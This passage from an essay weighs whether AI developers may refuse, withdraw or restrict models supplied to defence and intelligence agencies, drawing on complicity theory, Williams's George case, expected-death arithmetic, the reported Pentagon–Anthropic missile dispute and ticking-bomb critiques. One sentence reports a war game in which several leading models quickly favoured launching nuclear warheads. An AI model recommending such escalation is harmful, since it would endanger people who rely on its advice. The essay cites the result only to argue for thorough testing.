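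Jeff McMahan tested this idea with two examples in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawal of Aid* (1993). In the first, a boy stops a leak in a dike with his finger, gets bored and hungry after many hours, and walks away, and the town floods. In the second, a worker seals a cracked pipe that would have poisoned a town's water, then returns a year later and removes the seal. McMahan thought that the boy lets people die while the worker kills them, and that the difference depends partly on whether the protection was complete or needed the person's continuing effort.

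By that test, a model that runs on its developer's servers is like the boy's finger, because the developer has to keep providing computing power and staff. A copy on the agency's own machines is more like the sealed pipe. If the developer could disable that copy remotely, doing so would be very hard to defend.

McMahan's test leaves out the customer's reliance on the tool. A swimmer who goes far out because a lifeguard is on the beach has good reason to complain if the lifeguard leaves without warning. The lifeguard was free to turn down the job, but the swimmer would then have stayed closer to shore. Similarly, an agency may have cancelled its old software or stopped training its analysts because it had the new model. As Ma describes it, Emil Michael's alarm after the Maduro raid was largely about this kind of reliance.

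A developer can answer most of the complaint by giving notice and helping with the transition, as Amodei offered to do. The notice it owes depends on how long the agency needs to replace the model, which may be days for office work and half a year on a classified network. A developer that might want to withdraw should therefore put a phase-out period in the contract at the start, because it may otherwise have no decent way to do so.

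### Complicity in what an agency does

If a company supplies a model and an agency misuses it, the company may share the blame. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that someone is complicit if he contributes to another person's wrong without committing it himself, and knows or should know that he is contributing.

Lepora and Goodin think a helper's blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how much he contributed, and how freely and knowingly he did it. These factors work roughly like numbers multiplied together, so if any is close to zero, there is little blame. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose adds blame, even if the contribution was small. A contribution counts for more if the wrong depended on it, if it came close to the wrong in the chain of events, and if nobody could undo it.

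A company that sells a word processor to an intelligence agency contributes almost nothing to an illegal search, because any other word processor would do. A company that supplies a model to read a million people's records contributes far more, because the agency could not carry out the search without something like it. The AI company would probably not share the agency's purpose, and on a classified network it might never learn of the search. But ignorance is a poor excuse if the company had good reason to expect the misuse and agreed to terms that prevented it from finding out.

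The excuse that a rival would have supplied the model anyway is also weaker than it seems. On Lepora and Goodin's account, a helper can contribute to a wrong that would probably have happened without him, as long as it might have depended on his help. If someone else would have replaced him, his help made less difference to the victims, but he still took part in the wrong.

But being complicit can be the right choice. After the 1994 genocide, more than a million Rwandans fled to camps in Zaire, along with many of the men who had organised the killing. These men controlled much of the food that aid agencies brought and used it to rebuild their forces. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left the camps late that year, while other agencies stayed to keep civilians alive. On Lepora and Goodin's account, an agency that stayed could be complicit in what the killers did and still be right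 to stay, if enough people would have died without its help.

That choice is much easier for a developer supplying a vaccine team, because the developer is unlikely to be contributing to a wrong and the benefit is large. The developer's position is worse when it supplies a general model to a secret programme that already buys records on millions of people. The possible wrong is then more likely and more central to what the model does. The company also has no refugees in front of it to weigh against that risk, only an official's assurance that the programme saves lives.

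### George the chemist

Williams invented a well-known example of a person who could refuse bad work but not stop it. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist is not keen on them either, but he points out that the work will continue without George, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research more zealously.

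Williams observed that under utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare, George should take the job. He objected that the theory reaches this answer too easily. It makes George as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, so another man's enthusiasm for weapons determines what George must do with his own life. George's actions flow from his convictions, and requiring him to set those convictions aside whenever acting against them would have better consequences is, Williams wrote, an attack on his integrity in the most literal sense. He concluded that George would be wrong to accept.

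Williams did not think that integrity should always come first. In his other example, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to release the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should do it, though not for the utilitarian's reasons. He thought it might matter that the people at risk were actual and present, rather than hypothetical or elsewhere.

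George's case supports developers that refuse to help with mass surveillance more than it supports those that refuse to help with biodefence. If a company believes that such surveillance violates a fundamental right, it is not obliged to do the work just because a competitor would. But George turned down work on weapons, while a developer that declined to design a treatment for anthrax would be refusing to help defend against them. To rely on George's case, the developer would need some other commitment that the project violated.

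It is also doubtful whether a company can have integrity in Williams's sense. Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind, has to live with her convictions, whereas a company has published principles that its board can change, as Google did when it dropped its promise on weapons. Still, people may have joined the company because of those principles and spent years on work that depends on them. When executives drop a principle, they impose something like George's problem on all of them.

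A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results alone, would reply that George is being squeamish, because his clean conscience does nothing for the people whom faster weapons research might kill. Williams thought this charge begged the question. George regards his reluctance as a sign that the work is wrong, not as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against other people's deaths, and calling him squeamish does not show that he is mistaken.

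The consequentialist's better reply is the older chemist's own argument that there may be fewer weapons if George takes the job and works slowly. Similarly, a cautious developer might accept a Pentagon contract to keep it from a competitor with weaker safeguards. But this plan works only if George stays slow. The laboratory may promote faster people over him, and after ten years he may enjoy the work. A company with shareholders and a large defence contract is under at least as much pressure to become as zealous as the competitor it wanted to exclude.

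A refusal may also influence others. Williams mentioned this and dismissed it in George's case, because nobody would notice the precedent set by an unknown chemist. A frontier developer is far more visible. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, hundreds of employees at rival companies urged their own leaders to do the same. Someone who cares only about results may therefore have a reason to refuse that George did not have. However, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours, which suggests that the effect can be weak.

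### A sum of expected deaths

Consequentialists need a way to compare a tool's benefits with its harms. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, so the expected number of deaths is 100 a year. If a company's tool would cut that chance by a tenth, to 0.9%, it would save an expected 10 lives a year. But if rivals would supply nine-tenths of that benefit, the company's refusal would add only 1 expected death a year.

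The expected number of additional deaths per year from refusing access is p × D × r × (1 − s), where p is the yearly chance of an attack, D is the number of deaths in an attack, r is the proportion by which the tool cuts the chance of an attack, and s is the share of the benefit that rivals would supply. Changing one input at a time gives very different estimates.

| What changes | Expected deaths a year from refusing |
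|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| The chance of an attack is 0.1%, not 1% | 0.1 |
| An attack would kill 1 million people, not 10,000 | 100 |
| The tool cuts the chance by a hundredth, not a tenth | 0.1 |
| Rivals supply none of the benefit | 10 |
| Rivals supply 99% of the benefit | 0.1 |

Nobody knows most of these numbers to within a factor of ten. If the chance of an attack could be from 0.01% to 1%, and the deaths from 10,000 to 10 million, then refusing access could lead to between 0.01 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. Choosing different inputs can produce almost any answer, so a developer or official who presents a single figure deserves some suspicion.

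The sum also has to include misuse. If supplying the tool to several hundred scientists raises the yearly chance of the same kind of attack by 1 in 10,000, because one of them might turn out to be dangerous or lose a password, that adds 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1 expected death a year, which exactly cancels the benefit. The number of deaths per attack multiplies both sides equally, so the decision depends on whether access lowers the chance of an attack by more than it raises it.

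That calculation generously assumed that rivals would supply most of the benefit but create none of the risk. If they would also create nine-tenths of the risk, supplying the tool would add only 0.1 expected deaths from misuse and prevent 1, so the company should supply it. In general, if rivals would replace the same share of the harm as of the benefit, the company's choice matters less but the better option stays the same, so "someone else will do it anyway" doesn't support either side. That argument favours declining if the likely replacement is more careful than the company, and supplying if the replacement is more careless, as in George's laboratory.

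A tool can also do harm without causing deaths. A search of a whole population, for example, might put 50,000 innocent people under investigation. That harm is equivalent to 5 deaths if 10,000 wrongful investigations are as bad as one death, and to 0.05 deaths if it takes a million. No experiment can settle which rate is right, and many people would refuse to weigh investigations against deaths at all. Biodefence mostly avoids this difficulty, because designing a vaccine puts few people under suspicion. Whether it is wrong to withhold a biodefence tool therefore depends mainly on how much the tool helps defenders and how likely it is to help an attacker. For population searches, it depends on whether they find any terrorists and how much weight to give the harm to everyone else.

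### The missile question

Some officials argued from a hypothetical emergency in which no one would need to weigh the costs and benefits of access. In talks with Anthropic, Emil Michael asked Dario Amodei what would happen if missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. The two sides give different accounts of Amodei's answer, and reports differ on when and how Michael asked the question.

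According to Albergotti, the exchange took place in early December 2025 and concerned hypersonic missiles. People familiar with the administration said that Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during such an attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) places the meeting in January and describes a single intercontinental ballistic missile. In that account, a defence official characterised Amodei's reply as "You could call us and we'd work it out". Free Malaysia Today reports that officials also confirmed an exchange about intercontinental missiles.

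Anthropic denied the officials' account and said that every version of its proposed contract would have let the Pentagon use Claude for missile defence. Amodei repeated on 24 February that Claude could automate such defences. The two sides may have had more than one conversation, or may remember the same one differently. The Republic reports that Michael later connected the dispute to Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile-defence system, which would put American weapons in space. The draft contracts would show whether Anthropic had offered the exception, but not what Amodei said in conversation.

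If Amodei gave the answer that officials attribute to him, it was a bad one, because an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive and nobody should spend any of that time trying to reach a company executive. If Anthropic's account is right, the two sides did not disagree about missiles. Either way, an exception for missile defence would have solved the problem. The example does not support a demand for bulk analysis of Americans' data, because that analysis does not stop missiles.

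The question also assumes that the model would work, which Amodei doubted for fully autonomous weapons. The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions a nuclear war game at King's College London in which several leading models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, quickly favoured launching warheads. Recommending a nuclear strike is a different task from shooting down a missile, but the result is a good reason to test a model thoroughly before relying on it for either, since a defence system that mistakes an airliner for a missile would kill the people on board.

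A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception", repeating Michael's complaint about having to foresee every use. Dean Ball, who once advised the Trump administration on AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the solution was to cancel the contract.

### The critics of the ticking bomb

The missile question resembles an older argument about torture, in which the police have caught a terrorist who knows where a bomb is hidden but will not talk. The bomb will soon kill a great many people. May the police torture him? After the attacks of September 2001, the Harvard lawyer Alan Dershowitz put a question like this to many audiences and reported that virtually every hand went up in favour. Boris Johnson, Theresa May and two other senior British ministers also raised ticking-bomb cases before Parliament's intelligence committee, according to the Prindle Institute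 (2022), an American ethics centre.

Luban (2005), in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, called the assumptions behind ticking-bomb stories "intellectual fraud". The stories present torture as a rare exception, but people's reaction to that exception then becomes the justification for a standing practice with its own procedures and staff. Someone who approves of one interrogator torturing a prisoner to find one bomb has not considered what happens when a government trains hundreds of interrogators and lets them decide which prisoners know about bombs.

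Henry Shue conceded in 1978 that torture might be justified in a perfect ticking-bomb case, if one ever occurred. His *Torture in Dreamland* (2006) argued that the perfect case is of little use as a guide. The case assumes that the police have the right man, that he knows the answer, that he will give it quickly and truthfully, and that they will never torture anyone else. It also leaves out the organisation that has to exist beforehand. Torture that works in an emergency requires people who have practised it, and a government that keeps such people will find other uses for them.

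Scheppele's *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”* (2010) explains how the argument shifts the debate from whether to allow torture to how serious the danger has to be. Once people agree that saving some number of lives would justify torture, only the second question remains, and in a war on terrorism officials can always point to a serious danger. Officials have argued the same way about technology. Gelman (2006), in a post on Luban's essay, recalls that when they wanted access to encryption keys, they kept asking what would happen if they could not rescue a kidnapped girl because they could not decrypt something.

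These criticisms apply only partly to AI. Torture is a terrible thing to do to a prisoner even if it saves lives, but shooting down a missile wrongs nobody, and a missile-defence system harms no one while idle. A system for searching everyone's phone records can't work in an emergency unless the agency has already collected the records, so the public would bear much of the harm every day, even in years without an emergency. Shue's point about preparation is therefore a strong argument against keeping such a system for emergencies, but a very weak one against missile defence.

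Real emergencies are also more common than ticking bombs. Perhaps no government has ever faced a case that met all the conditions in the ticking-bomb story, but epidemics occur regularly, and officials have to act on them within days. Officials can reasonably ask what a developer would do in an epidemic, and the developer should give them a definite answer.

### Fixed rules, exceptions and case-by-case judgement

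A developer can answer such questions with a fixed rule, a rule with an exception for emergencies, or a promise to judge each case when it comes. J. J. C. Smart, Williams's co-author, argued that if a rule exists to make people happier, it is irrational to follow it when breaking it would make them happier still. He called following it anyway "rule worship". Writing each exception into the rule does not help, because nobody can foresee every contingency. Smart thought that a rule which dealt properly with all of them would amount to a single instruction to maximise probable benefit.

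Negotiations over military AI have gone in much the same direction. Michael first negotiated individual exceptions and eventually demanded one general permission. Smart's argument works best when the decision-maker is well informed and impartial. An agency that wants to run a search is not a neutral judge of whether it is necessary, and is unlikely to hear from the people the search would harm.

Rules can also do good that isn't visible in any single decision. Williams noted that a rule affects many acts besides acts of obeying it. If an agency knows that no supplier will ever help it search a whole city's phone records, it has less reason to buy the records, hire people to analyse them or plan operations that depend on them. It may do all of this before asking for help if it knows that the supplier will consider each request on its merits.

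A fixed rule can still produce a disaster in a true emergency. Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, imagined a politician who must decide whether to order the torture of a captured rebel leader who probably knows where his group has hidden bombs around the city. Walzer thought the politician might be right to give the order and yet do something seriously wrong, leaving him with dirty hands. In Walzer's view, he should admit this, feel guilty and, ideally, accept a punishment. John Q (2004), in *The ticking bomb problem*, draws a practical rule from a similar idea, which is to keep the prohibition and expect anyone who breaks it in an emergency to plead guilty.

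An agency could take that approach if its supplier can't block its use of a model. Officials could break an exclusion to stop an attack, then tell the supplier and Congress what they had done. The exclusion would otherwise remain in force. But the approach works only if officials confess and someone has the power to punish them. An official who runs a forbidden search on a secret network may tell no one, and the penalty for breaking a contract is far lighter than the penalty for torture.

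A written exception reflects more accurately what will happen, but officials may use it too often. Suppose that over ten years an agency faces one true emergency and 50 situations that look like one at first. If its officials invoke the exception in the true emergency and, by mistake, in 10% of the others, they will use it rightly once and wrongly five times. The exception is worth having only if it prevents more harm in the true emergency than it causes in the other five cases. That seems likely for an exception that lets a model analyse an unknown virus, since a false alarm wastes little more than laboratory time. It is much less likely for one that gives access to a city's phone records, because each mistake exposes everyone who lives there.

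Exceptions also tend to outlast the emergency. In a 1977 book, Walzer developed the idea of "supreme emergency", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* describes as a continuation of his earlier argument. His main example was the British bombing of German cities, which he thought defensible while Britain stood alone against the Nazis and had no other way to strike back. But most of the civilians killed in the raids died later in the war, when Britain had powerful allies and other means of fighting.

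An exception should therefore name the use it permits and an end date, and someone outside the agency should decide whether to renew it. The wording of an exception matters as much as the principle behind it. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic complained in February 2026 that the Pentagon's last offer kept the company's two exclusions but added language that would let officials disregard them "at will". If that description is accurate, the exclusions would not have bound the department.

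Case-by-case judgement is the most flexible arrangement and works well when there is time. If a vaccine laboratory waits two days for a developer's permission to run an unusual experiment, infections that double every 5 days will rise by about 32% in the meantime. The harm is real, but the delay may be acceptable if the experiment could also help someone make a virus deadlier. During a missile attack, there would be no time to ask for permission. Judging each case also exposes the developer's executives to repeated pressure from a large customer, and they may eventually allow something they would have refused at first.

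The best arrangement therefore depends on the use. Missile defence and the analysis of a new pathogen need permission in advance, because delay is dangerous and a mistaken use usually does limited harm. Dangerous experiments on pathogens suit individual review by people the laboratory can reach at night. Searching a whole population's private records is the best candidate for a fixed rule, because the harm begins with the preparations and nobody has yet shown that such searches find terrorists in time.
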